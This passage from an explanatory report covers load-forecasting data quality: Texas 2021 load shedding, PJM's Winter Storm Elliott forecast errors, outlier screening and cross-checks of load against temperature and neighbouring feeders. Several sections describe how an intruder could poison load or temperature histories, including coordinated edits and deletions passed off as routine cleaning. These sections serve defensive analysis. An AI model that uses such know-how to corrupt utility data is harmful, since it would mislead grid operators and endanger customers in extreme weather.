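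The simplest way to reconstruct demand is to add each hour's cut to the load recorded in that hour. Adding the largest cut to the highest recorded load gives 89,871 MW, about 13,000 MW above ERCOT's estimate of peak demand, because the highest load came a day before the largest cut.

The orders also leave out part of the missing demand. Ice brought down power lines, causing outages that nobody ordered. At 12:15 a.m. on 15 February, more than an hour before the first forced cuts, ERCOT had called on contracted customers to reduce load by 847 MW. Another group of contracted customers reduced load by 423 MW, and automatic relays disconnected about 276 MW more. ERCOT had also asked the public to save electricity, but the effect of that request is hard to measure because meters don't record electricity that people chose not to use.

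Adding the size of each ordered cut back to recorded demand also doesn't correct for the jump in consumption after reconnection, when recorded demand can be higher than it would have been without the cuts.

Another method does not use the orders. *A Preliminary Study on the Role of Energy Storage and Load Rationing* (2021) measured load shedding as the gap between predicted load and the load that remained after the cuts. This can also capture storm damage, but any error in the prediction becomes an error in the result. If the prediction comes from a model trained on little data from extreme cold, the reconstructed history will contain that model's errors, and the next model will be trained on them as if they were measurements.

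Simulations of the event give an idea of how large the errors can be. *An Open-source Model for Simulation and Corrective Measure Assessment* (2021) compares simulated and actual unserved energy in three stages:

| Stage | Actual (MWh) | Simulated (MWh) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts rising | 277,625 | 274,316 | −1.2% |
| Cuts stable | 292,778 | 331,210 | +13.1% |
| Load returning | 428,388 | 324,115 | −24.3% |

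If the stages are treated as consecutive, the actual figures add up to about 999,000 MWh, and the simulated total is 7% too low. The errors partly cancel in the total, but an hourly forecasting model would learn from each of them. The simulation was based only on public data, without ERCOT's detailed event logs. *How Much Demand Flexibility Could Have Spared Texas from the 2021 Outage?* (2022) reports a correlation of 0.88 between simulated and actual load shedding. This means the two curves rose and fell together, but the correlation would be the same if every simulated value were a quarter too low.

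The near-perfect forecast for 15 February doesn't confirm that 76,819 MW is right either. If the forecast and the estimate came from similar models, they would agree even where both were wrong. A more useful check is a reconstruction like the 2024 study of retrofits, which estimates demand from buildings' insulation, their heating equipment and the weather instead of from past load. It also has errors, because nobody knows the insulation and heating of every building.

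### PJM's practice

Some operators correct their histories routinely. PJM's *2024 Load Forecast Supplement* (2024) describes how the operator prepares the load history for its long-term forecasts. It starts with metered load and adds back three quantities:

$$L^{\text{history}}_t = L^{\text{metered}}_t + M_t + P_t + R_t$$

$M_t$ is the reduction from load management, in which customers agree to use less when the operator asks. $P_t$ is the reduction from programs that lower demand at peak hours, for example by adjusting thermostats. $R_t$ is an estimate of the output of customers' own solar panels, which meets demand that the grid's meters don't record. If metered load is 100,000 MW and the three additions are 2,000, 500 and 3,000 MW, the model trains on 105,500 MW.

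The list does not include forced load shedding. The same formula could account for it, but the amount would be harder to determine. PJM can estimate a thermostat program's effect from experience with it, but a utility in an emergency may not know exactly how much load was on the lines it disconnected.

In areas where data centers are growing quickly, PJM also subtracts their known consumption from the history and forecasts it separately. The series used to train the model can therefore legitimately differ from the meter readings by thousands of megawatts. Anyone checking the series for tampering would need the original readings and each correction in separate columns.

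For the pandemic, PJM took another approach and gave the model variables that switch on during the abnormal period:

$$L_t = f(\text{weather}_t,\ \text{calendar}_t) + \gamma B_t$$

$B_t$ equals 1 during the event and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ absorbs the average change in load. In the four-evening example, setting $B_t$ to 1 only on the 10°F evening would absorb the whole shortfall, and the line would again rise by 700 MW per degree. This gives the same forecast as deleting that evening but keeps the reading in the data. The method would work less well over the three days in Texas, because the cuts varied from hour to hour and a single $\gamma$ can only correct for their average.

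### The same curve from an attacker

An attacker who wanted forecasts to be too low in extreme cold could multiply the recorded load on the coldest evening by 0.72. In the example, 71,000 MW would become about 51,000 MW, the same value that load shedding produced. A model trained on either version would make the same errors, and no one could tell the cause from that number alone.

The screening rules from the previous section couldn't separate the two cases either. A grid-wide blackout, such as the one that hit mainland Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, is easier to spot because consumption collapses everywhere at once. What a model learns from such a blackout depends heavily on whether the archive records those hours as zeros, leaves them blank or fills them with forecasts.

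In Texas, several outside records support load shedding as the cause. The times and sizes of the orders match the fall in load. The orders also have a known geographical pattern, because Magness published the share each utility had to cut. An order for 20,000 MW meant about 7,200 MW at Oncor, 5,000 MW at CenterPoint in Houston and 740 MW at Austin Energy. Utilities had trouble rotating such large cuts, so their records won't match these figures exactly. But if an attacker changed only the statewide total, the utilities' own records would show no cuts.

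Load figures can also be checked against generation. In the control-room readings, load exceeds generation by about 1,200 MW at almost every step, which is close to ERCOT's import limit, and both fell together as the cuts took effect. If someone had lowered only the load figures afterwards, the gap would have shrunk or turned negative. At 1:50 a.m. the gap is just 196 MW, but a load of 62,469 MW instead of 61,469 MW would make it 1,196 MW, so the likely cause is a mistyped digit. Comparing the two figures reveals the inconsistency but can't distinguish a typing error from a deliberate edit. It would also miss a false generation figure if the operator had calculated load from it.

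Frequency is harder to forge after the event because it is nearly the same across a connected grid, and anyone with a suitable instrument can record it. The drop to about 59.3 Hz and the recovery that followed are consistent with a shortage of generation and a sudden cut in load. However, frequency was back to normal shortly after 2 a.m., and by 2:30 a.m. the grid was stable with 9,000 MW still disconnected. Frequency data are therefore evidence of the first cuts but do not measure the 20,000 MW that ERCOT was cutting that evening.

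Outage logs could fill this gap if they recorded how many customers lost power and when. The federal entry for the Texas load shedding lists both the demand lost and the number of customers affected as "Unknown". The entry confirms an emergency happened, but an attacker could have lowered the readings further during the same hours without contradicting it.

The logs also become a target once a company uses them to reconstruct demand. If an intruder changed the 20,000 MW cut in the example to 15,000 MW, the reconstructed demand would be 66,000 MW instead of 71,000 MW, even though every meter reading was still correct. The logs need the same protection as the load history, and preferably a second copy at the utilities that made the cuts.

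Smaller events are harder to recognize without such records. The Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid north of Texas, cut up to 2,718 MW for about three hours on 16 February, or 6% of the record winter load it had reached the day before. ERCOT's forecast made five days before 15 February missed that day's estimated peak by 9%, so a 6% dip could easily look like forecasting error.

Without the orders, logs or generation data, the modeller can't tell whether low load in severe cold came from outages or tampering. They can still leave those hours out so that the model isn't trained on them as ordinary demand. The readings from before and after the event remain usable if utilities cut customers off, but if someone altered the archive, those readings may have been changed too.

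## Winter Storm Elliott and real demand that looked like an error

The Texas record for February 2021 shows too little demand because utilities had cut customers off. In PJM, Winter Storm Elliott pushed demand at Christmas 2022 far above its usual level for those dates, and the readings were correct. PJM disconnected nobody, so the only demand missing from the record is a reduction of 1,100 to 2,400 MW by customers who had agreed to cut back.

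In *Winter Storm Elliott*, Glazer (2023) showed PJM's preliminary figures to an industry forum less than three weeks after the storm. One chart labels the weekend's load an "extreme outlier in magnitude and timing". Removing extreme outliers is a common step before training a model, and here it would remove the kind of day that PJM's models had just failed to forecast.

### The forecasts for 23 and 24 December

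The fullest account is PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Event Analysis and Recommendation Report* (2023). PJM buys weather forecasts from three companies for 28 weather stations. Several models turn these into load forecasts, which PJM combines in a weighted average. Staff then adjust the result for known biases.

On Thursday 22 December, PJM staff raised their forecast of Friday's peak from 124,600 MW to about 127,000 MW and made a preliminary forecast of 124,000 MW for Saturday's peak. Early on Friday, load came in below the forecast. Staff concluded that the holiday was reducing demand and would do so on Saturday too. PJM's forecast of Saturday's peak ended up about 2,300 MW below the preliminary one. Meanwhile, the cold front was crossing the region, and load rose from 88,237 MW in the hour ending at 5 a.m. on Friday to 133,096 MW in the hour ending at 10 p.m.

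| Day | Forecast peak (MW) | Actual peak (MW) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday 23 December | 126,968 | 136,010 | −6.6% |
| Saturday 24 December | 121,723 | 131,113 | −7.2% |

PJM added the agreed reductions, known as demand response, back into the actual peaks. Sotkiewicz (2023), in *Winter Storm Elliot PJM Performance*, traced how the forecasts changed as the storm approached. The last column below recalculates his errors with PJM's actual peaks:

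| Hour forecast | Time of issue | Forecast (MW) | Error (Sotkiewicz) | Error (PJM's actual peak) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 Dec, 6 p.m. | 22 Dec, 5:45 a.m. | 123,499 | −9.32% | −9.20% |
| 23 Dec, 6 p.m. | 22 Dec, 11:45 a.m. | 125,821 | −7.62% | −7.49% |
| 23 Dec, 6 p.m. | 23 Dec, 11:45 a.m. | 125,475 | −7.87% | −7.75% |
| 23 Dec, 6 p.m. | 23 Dec, 5:45 p.m. | 130,409 | −4.25% | −4.12% |
| 24 Dec, 8 a.m. | 23 Dec, 5:45 a.m. | 119,745 | −8.62% | −8.67% |
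| 24 Dec, 8 a.m. | 23 Dec, 5:45 p.m. | 120,177 | −8.29% | −8.34% |
| 24 Dec, 8 a.m. | 23 Dec, 11:45 p.m. | 126,155 | −3.73% | −3.78% |
| 24 Dec, 8 a.m. | 24 Dec, 5:45 a.m. | 129,244 | −1.37% | −1.43% |

At 5:45 p.m. on Friday, PJM's forecast for 6 p.m. was still 4% too low. PJM had barely changed its forecast for Saturday morning during the day, then raised it by about 6,000 MW in the six hours before midnight.

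The error of −8.62% agrees well with PJM's own data. Sotkiewicz put Saturday's actual load at 131,041 MW (128,541 MW metered plus 2,500 MW of demand response), only 72 MW below PJM's figure. Leaving out demand response changes the error much more, putting the same forecast only 6.8% below the metered load.

PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Frequently Asked Questions* (2023) gives a third pair of errors, with the models under-forecasting demand by about 8% on Friday and 9% on Saturday. These figures probably refer to forecasts before staff adjusted them. The original forecasts were 8.4% too low for Friday, at 124,600 MW, and 8.7% too low for Saturday, at 119,745 MW.

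PJM also had to revise the actual load. It first estimated that Friday's demand would have been about 140,000 MW without demand response. Operators had expected customers to cut 4,336 MW, but later customer data showed a cut of only about 1,100 MW, so the corrected peak is about 4,000 MW lower. The event report also gives Saturday's evening peak as approximately 136,000 MW, although it puts the day's highest load at 131,113 MW. The earlier list of questions and answers gives about 126,000 MW for that evening, so one digit in the report is probably wrong. Copying the 136,000 MW figure into a data history would create an error of about 10,000 MW without an attack.

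### Why the models missed

Temperatures in the PJM region fell by 29°F in 12 hours on 23 December, breaking the previous record of 22°F, set in 2014. *A Perfect Storm of Uncertainty*, by an analyst at the forecasting firm Itron, explains why such a drop makes demand hard to forecast. Many models have what he called a "late-to-the-party" problem. They use yesterday's temperature as well as today's, which helps in steady weather but makes the forecast lag when the weather changes suddenly.

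Suppose a model gives today's temperature an invented weight of 75% and yesterday's 25%. After a drop of 29°F, it treats the day as about 7°F warmer than it is. In its review of a later storm, PJM equated 2°F of extra cold with roughly 2,000 MW, so this lag could make the forecast about 7,000 MW too low, which is of the same order as PJM's error during Elliott.

The timing of the holiday also contributed to the forecast error. Christmas Eve had last fallen on a Saturday in 2016, and companies differed over whether to close on the Friday, the Monday or both. PJM had tended to forecast too much load on holidays in earlier years, so its team had changed its procedures to correct for this. This time the correction lowered the forecast when it should have been higher. Friday's low morning load could have come from closed offices or from cold air that had not yet reached most customers, and the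 team acted on the first explanation.

PJM's models were also trained on a short history, from mid-2019 to mid-2022. Itron gives three to five years as typical for short-term models. Sotkiewicz lists PJM's ten highest winter peaks before Elliott, and the most recent was on 31 January 2019, a few months before the training data began. The three-year window alone therefore excluded all ten, without any screening rule. A five-year history with the same end date would have included two of them, but neither was near Christmas.

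Forecasters have reason to prefer recent data because solar panels, data centers and new appliances change how load responds to temperature. Remote work since the pandemic has also made older holidays a less reliable guide. But a short history can miss rare conditions. Yes Energy, a vendor of load forecasts, trains its model on 11 years of history because holidays are so infrequent.

At one weather station that Itron examined, temperatures had stayed between about 12°F and 86°F from 2016 until the storm, when they fell below that range. With no days that cold in the data, nobody could be sure how demand would respond. Load kept rising as the temperature fell, although it could have levelled off once every heater was running continuously.

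Sotkiewicz argued that PJM should have looked at the weather and ignored the calendar. He compared the storm with 30 January 2014, when similar cold produced a peak of 136,437 MW, 0.3% above the actual peak on 23 December. The agreement is partly luck, because he chose that day after the storm and demand patterns had almost nine years to change. Still, the 2014 data were a better guide to the storm than anything in the training data.

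Better training data would not have removed the whole error. Itron reported that weather forecasts had predicted the steep drop in temperature days ahead, but Energy Connects' *Millions of Americans Urged to Cut Power Use and Keep Grid Stable* quotes PJM's Mike Bryson as saying that the company underestimated how cold it would get. A load model given temperatures that are too high will forecast too little winter demand, even if it was trained on many similar storms.

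### Which rules would flag the storm

PJM's demand during Elliott was not extreme in absolute terms. Friday's peak was not among PJM's ten highest winter peaks, and it roughly matched the peak PJM had expected for an average winter. Demand in every hour would have been within EIA's limit of 1.5 times the highest past demand.

A rule that compares each value with the same date in earlier years would have flagged all of 24 December. The lowest load that day was higher than the highest load on any 24 December in the previous decade, and about 40,000 MW above the next-highest minimum for the date. An analyst who saw only the load and the calendar could easily mistake this for a wrong scaling constant or a double-counted power station. Screening of the national record similarly flagged correct values when demand shifted with a quick change in the weather.

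Deleting the flagged hours would leave the next model with no more training data on such storms than the last one had. Replacing them with a seasonal average would be worse, because the history would then show ordinary demand during a record drop in temperature. An intruder could also exploit a rule of deleting flagged hours by removing the storm data from the archive and marking those hours as outliers. The edit would leave no false number to find and would resemble routine cleaning.

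### Two cold days out of 92

A small invented example shows what deletion costs. Suppose a winter has 90 ordinary days and two very cold ones:

| Temperature | Number of days | Peak demand (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| 40°F | 18 | 100,000 |
| 35°F | 18 | 103,000 |
| 30°F | 18 | 106,000 |
| 25°F | 18 | 109,000 |
| 20°F | 18 | 112,000 |
| 10°F | 1 | 124,000 |
| 5°F | 1 | 130,000 |

Demand rises by 600 MW for each degree the temperature falls, down to 20°F. Below that, backup heaters switch on and demand rises by 1,200 MW per degree. If the next cold snap reaches 0°F, demand will be 136,000 MW.

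One model fits a straight line by least squares. The other allows the line to bend at 20°F:

$$\hat L = a + b\,(40 - T) + c\,\max(0,\ 20 - T)$$

Here $T$ is the temperature, $b$ is the ordinary increase per degree, and $c$ is the extra increase in severe cold. Their forecasts for 0°F are:

| Model | Trained without the two cold days (MW) | Trained with them (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 124,000 | about 126,000 |
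| Line with a bend | 124,000 | 136,000 |

Without the cold days, the last term of the formula is zero on every day in the history, so the data contain no information about $c$. If the modeller leaves $c$ at zero, the forecast is 12,000 MW, or 8.8%, too low. Keeping the cold days solves the problem for the model with a bend but barely improves the straight line, because 90 ordinary days outweigh two cold ones. The modeller has to keep the extremes and choose a model that can fit them.

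Ordinary accuracy tests would not reveal the damage. The straight line trained without the cold days fits the other 90 days perfectly, so its MAPE on the cleaned data is zero, while the line trained on all 92 days is off by about 500 MW at 40°F. If the modeller also removes the cold days from the test data, the model that will do worse in the next cold snap will score better.

### Averages that hide the storm days

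A long average hides a storm's errors just as it would hide an attack on a few evening hours. For example, *System Operations Report* (Smith and Kimmel, 2026) gives PJM's average peak error for January 2026 as 1.87%, even though that month included Winter Storm Fern, when some of PJM's forecasts were several percent too high.

After Elliott, an expert named Silverstein told S&P Global that mean error was "wholly inappropriate" for judging load forecasts, because the size of the misses is what matters. PJM's storm reviews come closer to what she wanted, since they show the error for each day. The event report also compares the errors on 23 and 24 December over five years.

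A fairer test of a cleaning rule would train one model on the cleaned history and another on the full one, then compare both on a storm absent from both training sets and report the error for those days separately. PJM already does part of this through routine backcasts, in which forecasters run a model on past conditions and compare the result with what happened (PJM, 2023). But a backcast of Elliott is a real test only if the model was not trained on data from that storm.

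### Gerri and Fern

PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Report Stakeholder Session* (2023) lists a cautious recommendation to "evaluate opportunities for improvements" to how PJM forecasts load in extreme weather. By January 2024, PJM (2024) listed an evaluation of its short-term forecasting as complete.

For the 2024 forecast, PJM made a more specific change to its long-term planning model by adding a third cold-weather variable, with another breakpoint for very low temperatures. The variable works like the bend in the example, and estimating its size also requires very cold days in the history. But PJM uses that model to plan years ahead, so the change did not affect the day-ahead forecasts, which had underestimated demand during Elliott.

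Winter Storm Gerri came in mid-January 2024. According to PJM's *Winter Storm Gerri* (2024), load peaked at 134,777 MW on 17 January, close to the level during Elliott, and the forecast error stayed within PJM's 3% threshold. The forecast was much better than the one for Elliott, but Gerri was also easier to predict. The cold spread across the region over several days, the peak came on a working Wednesday, and Philadelphia's low was 14°F, compared with 7°F during Elliott. PJM may have trained its models on data from Elliott by then, but the slides do not show how much that helped.

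The first cold spell of a season could still make load hard to forecast. In mid-December 2025, load reached 136,467 MW, and PJM's *Cold Weather Operations* (2026) lists load forecasting among the challenges because this was the winter's first cold event. Temperatures were also lower than forecast.

During Winter Storm Fern in late January 2026, PJM made the opposite error and forecast too much load. On 22 January, it forecast 147,347 MW for the morning of 27 January (*January Cold Weather Operations*, 2026). PJM started from the record winter peak of about 144,000 MW, set a year earlier, and added about 2,000 MW for load growth and another 2,000 MW for colder weather. The highest load of the event was 140,049 MW, on 29 January, so the forecast for 27 January was at least 5% too high.

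That forecast was made five days ahead, whereas the final Elliott forecasts were made one day ahead. But even two days ahead, PJM's forecast was still almost 4% above the actual peak. On 27 January, PJM expected demand to peak at 145,300 MW on 29 January, according to PA Environment Daily's *PJM Continues Cold Weather Operations, Projects Breaking Winter Peak Demand Record* (2026).

Most of the error on 27 January probably came from the weather forecast. Effective temperature, which adjusts for wind, was 6°F higher than predicted. At 1,000 MW per degree, this explains about 6,000 MW of the error, leaving at least 1,300 MW from other causes. PJM also blamed closed schools and government offices. It has to publish the day-ahead forecast by 1 p.m., but schools announce closures between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m., and PJM gets no closure data in a common format.

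Fern was unusual more for how long demand stayed high than for its peaks. *Winter Storm Fern* (Romero Luna, 2026), an analysis by PJM's independent market monitor, found that load averaged 125,573 MW over ten days, 5.6% above any other ten-day period in PJM's history, although no single hour set a record. A rule that flags sustained shifts might therefore flag these correct readings, as it might those from the pandemic.

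### The case against keeping every extreme

Forecasting too much load is also expensive. During Fern, PJM paid $805 million in uplift, which covers generators' costs when market revenue doesn't. Romero Luna does not attribute this sum to the load forecast, and PJM had other reasons to commit plants early, such as doubts about gas supply. But a model that forecast very high demand in every cold spell because it was trained on Elliott would add to such costs.

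A rare day distorts a forecast most when the model doesn't account for what caused it. Suppose a forecaster estimates the minimum load on Christmas Eve by averaging the minimums from the last three years. Elliott's minimum was about 40,000 MW above the next highest, so including it would raise the average by at least 13,000 MW, and the forecast for the next mild Christmas Eve would be too high by about that much. Deleting Elliott would improve this forecast, but a model that used temperature would not need the deletion.

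An unusual holiday can also make a model underestimate the effect of cold. If both cold days in the example had been holidays that reduced demand by 5,000 MW, recorded demand would be 119,000 MW at 10°F and 125,000 MW at 5°F. Without a holiday variable, the model with a bend would forecast about 128,000 MW for a working day at 0°F, almost 8,000 MW too low. Fern could have a similar effect on PJM's models if the history included the cold but not the closures.

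The few extreme readings also strongly affect forecasts when a model can respond to them. Lowering the 5°F reading by 5,000 MW would reduce the forecast for 0°F by about 4,600 MW, even though the other 91 readings were correct. The same change to one of the 20°F readings would move that forecast by only about 90 MW. An attacker trying to spoil cold-snap forecasts would therefore gain most by altering readings from the coldest days, for which the modeller also has the fewest comparable readings to check against. Giving these readings less weight instead of deleting them would limit the damage, but the model would also learn less from a real storm.

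For Elliott, it is better to keep the load readings and add columns for what made the days unusual: the temperature and how fast it fell, the holiday, and the demand response. A model can then separate some of these effects, although one storm is too little data to do so precisely. The storm also has to remain in the training data. If PJM still used three-year windows ending in the middle of the year, Elliott would have dropped out of them in mid-2026 without anyone deciding to delete it.

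## Checking load records against temperature and neighbouring feeders

PJM's load on 24 December 2022 looked wrong compared with earlier Christmas Eves but plausible given the temperature. Checking load against a second record can therefore prevent the deletion of a true reading that a rule based on load alone would remove. It can also reveal a false reading, provided the fault or intruder changed only one of the two records.

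Masoud Sobhani built one check that compares load with temperature and another that compares the loads of neighbouring substations. He did this work at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte, supervised by the load-forecasting researcher Tao Hong.

### Predicting temperature from load

Forecasters normally predict load from temperature. Sobhani (2017), in *A Load-Based Temperature Prediction Model for Anomaly Detection*, instead predicted temperature from load to look for errors in the weather record, which most earlier studies had assumed to be correct. Sobhani, Hong and Martin (2020), in *Temperature anomaly detection for electric load forecasting*, warned that the temperatures power companies buy from commercial vendors can still have many defects after quality control.

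Load alone does not determine temperature, because demand rises in both cold and hot weather. Sobhani fitted one regression for the cold side and another for the warm side, and chose between them by the average temperature for that month and hour. With a dividing line of 61°F, an April reading at 8 a.m. (average 54°F) goes to the cold side and one at noon (average 65°F) to the warm side. In simplified form, each regression is

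$$\hat T_t = a_{m,h} + b_{w,h} + \sum_{i=-3}^{3} f^{(i)}_{m,h}(L_{t+i})$$

Here $\hat T_t$ is the predicted temperature, $L$ is the load, and $m$, $w$ and $h$ are the month, weekday and hour. Each $f$ is a cubic curve whose shape depends on the month and hour. The sum runs from three hours before to three hours after, partly because demand responds to temperature with a delay. The full model also includes a long-term trend and holidays.

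The model's temperature predictions had an average error of 2.36°F on data from a US utility, released for a 2014 forecasting competition. To check a history, Sobhani fitted the model to it and flagged every hour in which the recorded and predicted temperatures differed by more than the average difference plus one standard deviation.

He tested this by picking 10% to 40% of the hours in two years of data at random and raising their temperatures by 5% to 40%. He then trained a standard load-forecasting model on the corrupted data, once with the flagged hours and once without them:

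| Hours altered | Temperature increase | Altered hours missed | Honest hours flagged | Load MAPE with flagged hours | Load MAPE without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 80% | 6% | 6.07% | 6.06% |
| 10% | 40% | 4% | 2% | 7.49% | 6.12% |
| 40% | 5% | 83% | 4% | 6.69% | 6.49% |
| 40% | 40% | 28% | under 1% | 10.63% | 8.24% |

The check missed most of the small changes because 5% of 60°F is only 3°F, close to the model's ordinary error. It also missed more of the large changes when more hours had false values, probably because those values pulled the regression towards them and raised the threshold.

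Raising temperature readings by a percentage makes the test easiest in warm weather. An increase of 40% adds 24°F to a reading of 60°F but only 4°F to a reading of 10°F. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well the check protects the coldest hours, which matter most for forecasting a winter peak.

Sobhani also ran the check on real New England data without inserting errors. He paired each of seven weather stations with each of eight load zones, making 56 pairs. The check flagged 3.4% to 8.5% of the hours, or roughly 600 to 1,500 hours per pair over two years. Some flagged readings were clearly wrong, such as temperatures that stayed identical for several hours. But by his count, removing the flagged hours improved the load forecast in only 32 of the 56 pairs, so many flagged readings may have been correct.

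He concluded that the data from Burlington, Vermont, were poor, because the check flagged many hours there and removing them improved six of eight forecasts. Distance is at least part of the explanation, since Burlington is far from every zone except Vermont. When he checked the seven stations against Vermont's own load, Burlington had the fewest flags.

### Which of the two records is wrong

A mismatch between load and temperature does not show which of the two is wrong. In the four-evening Texas example, load shedding left a reading of 51,000 MW on an evening of 10°F. Based on the other three evenings, that load would be expected at about 39°F, so the check would flag the temperature even though it is correct. Deleting the whole hour would happen to help a demand model, because shedding had held the load below demand. Replacing the temperature with 39°F would remove the coldest evening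 from the history.

Sobhani (2020) recognized this problem in *Delivery Point Load Forecasting*. He used uncorrected temperatures to clean the load data and uncorrected load data to clean the temperatures, and suggested that several rounds of cleaning might work better.

He also tried comparing each weather station with several load zones and removing a temperature reading only if it was inconsistent with the load in every zone. That way, an outage in one zone would not cause a correct reading to be removed. With six zones, the average load-forecast error fell only slightly, from 7.63% to 7.61%.

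None of these versions can detect a constant error that lasts for the whole history. If a thermometer always reads 3°F too high, the regression's constant term rises by 3°F and the mismatches stay the same. Comparing the station with others nearby could reveal the error.

### Load that moves between delivery points

A delivery point is a substation where a local network takes its supply from the transmission lines. Sobhani uses the term "load transfer" for network switching that moves load from one delivery point to another. Operators do this in response to failures and for maintenance. Switching can also balance load among feeders, relieve overloaded equipment and reduce losses, according to *An Efficient Approach to Short-Term Load Forecasting at the Distribution Level* (2016).

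Sobhani's data came from a US utility with 428 meters in 26 zones and covered 2006 to 2016. Engineers usually log transfers by hand, but some transfers were missing from the log, and some logged ones left no visible change in the load. Sobhani therefore inspected the charts himself and found 177 transfers. Three-quarters were temporary, and most of those lasted less than a month.

He then looked for ways to find transfers automatically. For two meters $A$ and $B$, his simpler method compares standard deviations (SD), which measure how much the readings vary:

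$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\mathrm{SD}(A+B)}{\mathrm{SD}(A)+\mathrm{SD}(B)}$$

Suppose $A$ reads 10 MW half the time, when $B$ reads 7 MW, and 6 MW the other half, when $B$ reads 11 MW. Each has a standard deviation of 2 MW, but their sum is always 17 MW, so the ratio is zero. Readings from two residential meters without a transfer rise and fall together, so the ratio is near one.

In one zone with nine meters, the method ranked the three transfers of 2009 first, second and 14th among 36 pairs. Several of the pairs ranked above the third transfer included a meter that seemed to serve industry. Its load followed a different pattern from its neighbours', which also lowers the ratio.

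The other method fits a load-forecasting model to each of two meters and to their sum. If the sum is much easier to fit, load has probably moved between the two. For one pair, the errors were 20.1% and 10.3% for the individual meters and 4.9% for their sum. This method ranked the same three transfers first, second and third.

Together the two methods found 94% of the transfers that Sobhani could see on a chart across the whole dataset, and he noted that others might be hidden. Even the partial transfers he found moved more than 80% of a meter's load on average, so the methods might do worse on a smaller transfer, such as a feeder losing 4 of its 10 MW for an afternoon.

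His remedy is to add up meters that exchange load and forecast the total. This cut the forecast error from 20.1% to 9.4% for one group of three meters, and improved the forecasts for about two-thirds of the 24 groups. However, the total doesn't show the load at each substation, and it would hide an attack that moved false load from one meter's record to another's.

After grouping, Sobhani looked for remaining anomalies by comparing each load reading with a model's estimate. One meter had a long gap in April 2014 and no matching transfer. Removing the hours that differed from the estimate by more than three standard deviations cut its forecast error from 9.5% to 7.1%. He suggested an outage as the cause because he had ruled out a transfer, without confirming it in an outage log. A meter fault or a false entry would also have had no matching transfer.

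### Feeder A falls by 4 MW

If the load on feeder A falls from 10 to 6 MW while the load on feeder B rises from 7 to 11 MW, the total stays at 17 MW, which suggests that the operator switched load from A to B. Real figures will rarely match exactly, because customers' consumption changes during the event and the operator may divide the load among several feeders. An intruder who could edit both records could create the same pattern.

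If load on feeder A falls and no other feeder's load rises, the cause could be an outage, a meter fault, manipulation or a large customer disconnecting. *Loadability Assessment for Large-Load Integration* (2026) reports that nearly 4,000 MW of data-center load in northern Virginia disconnected unexpectedly in July 2026. Such a drop can happen without a switching order or a rise on a neighbouring feeder.

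Customers' meters can help distinguish switching from an outage. At Alliander, Bouman and colleagues compared each substation's reading with an estimate built up from customers' consumption. After switching, the substation's reading falls while customers' meters continue to record normal use, whereas in an outage both should fall. But the estimate uses modelled consumption for customers without readable smart meters, and modelled consumption doesn't fall when the line fails.

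Other records should contain different traces for each cause:

| Cause | Nearby weather stations | Neighbouring feeders | Outage log | Meter status messages | Maintenance records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty weather station | Disagree with the faulty one | Normal | No entry | Normal | Perhaps a sensor repair |
| Faulty feeder meter | Agree with each other | No matching rise | No entry | Perhaps an error code | Later repair or replacement |
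| Communication gap | Gaps if they use the same link | Gaps if they use the same link | No entry | Late or missing | Repair of the link |
| Outage | Perhaps wind, ice or lightning | No matching rise; some may fall too | Entry with times | Loss and return of power | Repair crew's report |
| Switching | Nothing unusual | Rise by about the same total | Perhaps a brief interruption | Mostly normal | Switching order, if logged |
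| Large customer disconnects | Nothing unusual | No matching rise | Perhaps no entry | Customer's meter shows the drop | Perhaps only in the customer's records |
| Extreme cold or heat | All show it | Most rise together | Perhaps some outages | Normal | Nothing needed |
| Altered record of feeder A | Nothing unusual | No matching rise | No entry | Normal | Nothing that explains the drop |

In the last row, the only evidence of tampering is the absence of signs of other causes. This evidence is weak when logs are incomplete, as they were at Sobhani's utility. It is stronger if customers' meters show normal consumption, the switches never moved and the feeder meter passes a test.

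Comparing alarms with a list of known events can also help. *Physics-Informed Fractional Load Forecasting With Memory-Aware Break Detection for Reserve Scheduling* (2026) applied a detector of sudden shifts to New England load. It raised 11 alarms over nine test years, and eight dated the change to within days of a documented event. These eight came in pairs around events such as the ice storm of December 2008 and the blizzard of January 2015, with the second alarm marking the recovery. The other three could have had undocumented natural causes or been false alarms, so they are not evidence of an attack.

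### When both records fail together

All these checks assume that whatever makes one record wrong does not also make the other wrong. Checking load against temperature also relies on the two moving together.

Suppose each of two records is wrong in 1% of hours. If the errors are independent, both are wrong at once in

$$0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.0001$$

of all hours, or about one hour a year. If half of each record's errors come from the same storms, both are wrong in at least 0.5% of hours, or about 44 hours a year.

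An ice storm can cause errors in both load and weather records by cutting the link that carries a substation's load and weather sensor readings. If the archive repeats the last value of each, the check would at first pass both false readings, because the two values were correct just before the link failed and still fit together. The same storm might also delay the meters' status messages and leave crews too busy to update their records.

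Two records can also share a source. The utility in Sobhani's study bought temperatures from two vendors that had 14 weather stations in common. In many cases their figures for the same station were identical, which does not confirm that the thermometer was right. In others they differed considerably, so at least one vendor's file was wrong or had been changed in processing. Imputation creates a similar problem in load data. If software fills a gap using demand in neighbouring areas, agreement with those areas is not evidence that the filled value is correct.

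A comparison record that can reveal faults may not reveal tampering. Data from a nearby weather station can reveal a broken thermometer, but if both stations' data come from the same vendor, an intruder there could alter both. A second vendor's copy of the same station's data can reveal an edit to the first vendor's file, but both copies will contain the thermometer's errors. Neighbouring feeders have separate meters, but their readings are often stored in one archive, where a single stolen password might give access to all of them.

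Yue, Hong and Wang (2019), in *Descriptive analytics based anomaly detection for cybersecure load forecasting*, were concerned with coordinated attacks by sophisticated attackers. Some poisoning experiments alter load and temperature together. In the Texas example, an attacker could change the record for the coldest evening from 71,000 MW at 10°F to 51,000 MW at 39°F. The new pair lies on the same line as the other three evenings, so Sobhani's check would find no mismatch.

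Keeping the load and temperature records consistent limits what the attacker can achieve. A straight-line model trained on the altered data would still learn that demand rises by 700 MW per degree. But the history would no longer contain an evening below 20°F, so it would lose the same information as if an analyst had deleted the coldest evening as an outlier.

To hide this change from a comparison with other weather stations, the attacker would have to alter those stations' records as well. Government archives are useful for this comparison because an intruder in a power company's systems cannot normally edit them. The archives often contain missing values and incorrect readings, so a disagreement with the company's file still needs an explanation. A log of edits kept on a separate system could show whether somebody changed the company's copy after it arrived.

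## Poisoning experiments on load forecasting and their supposedly clean data

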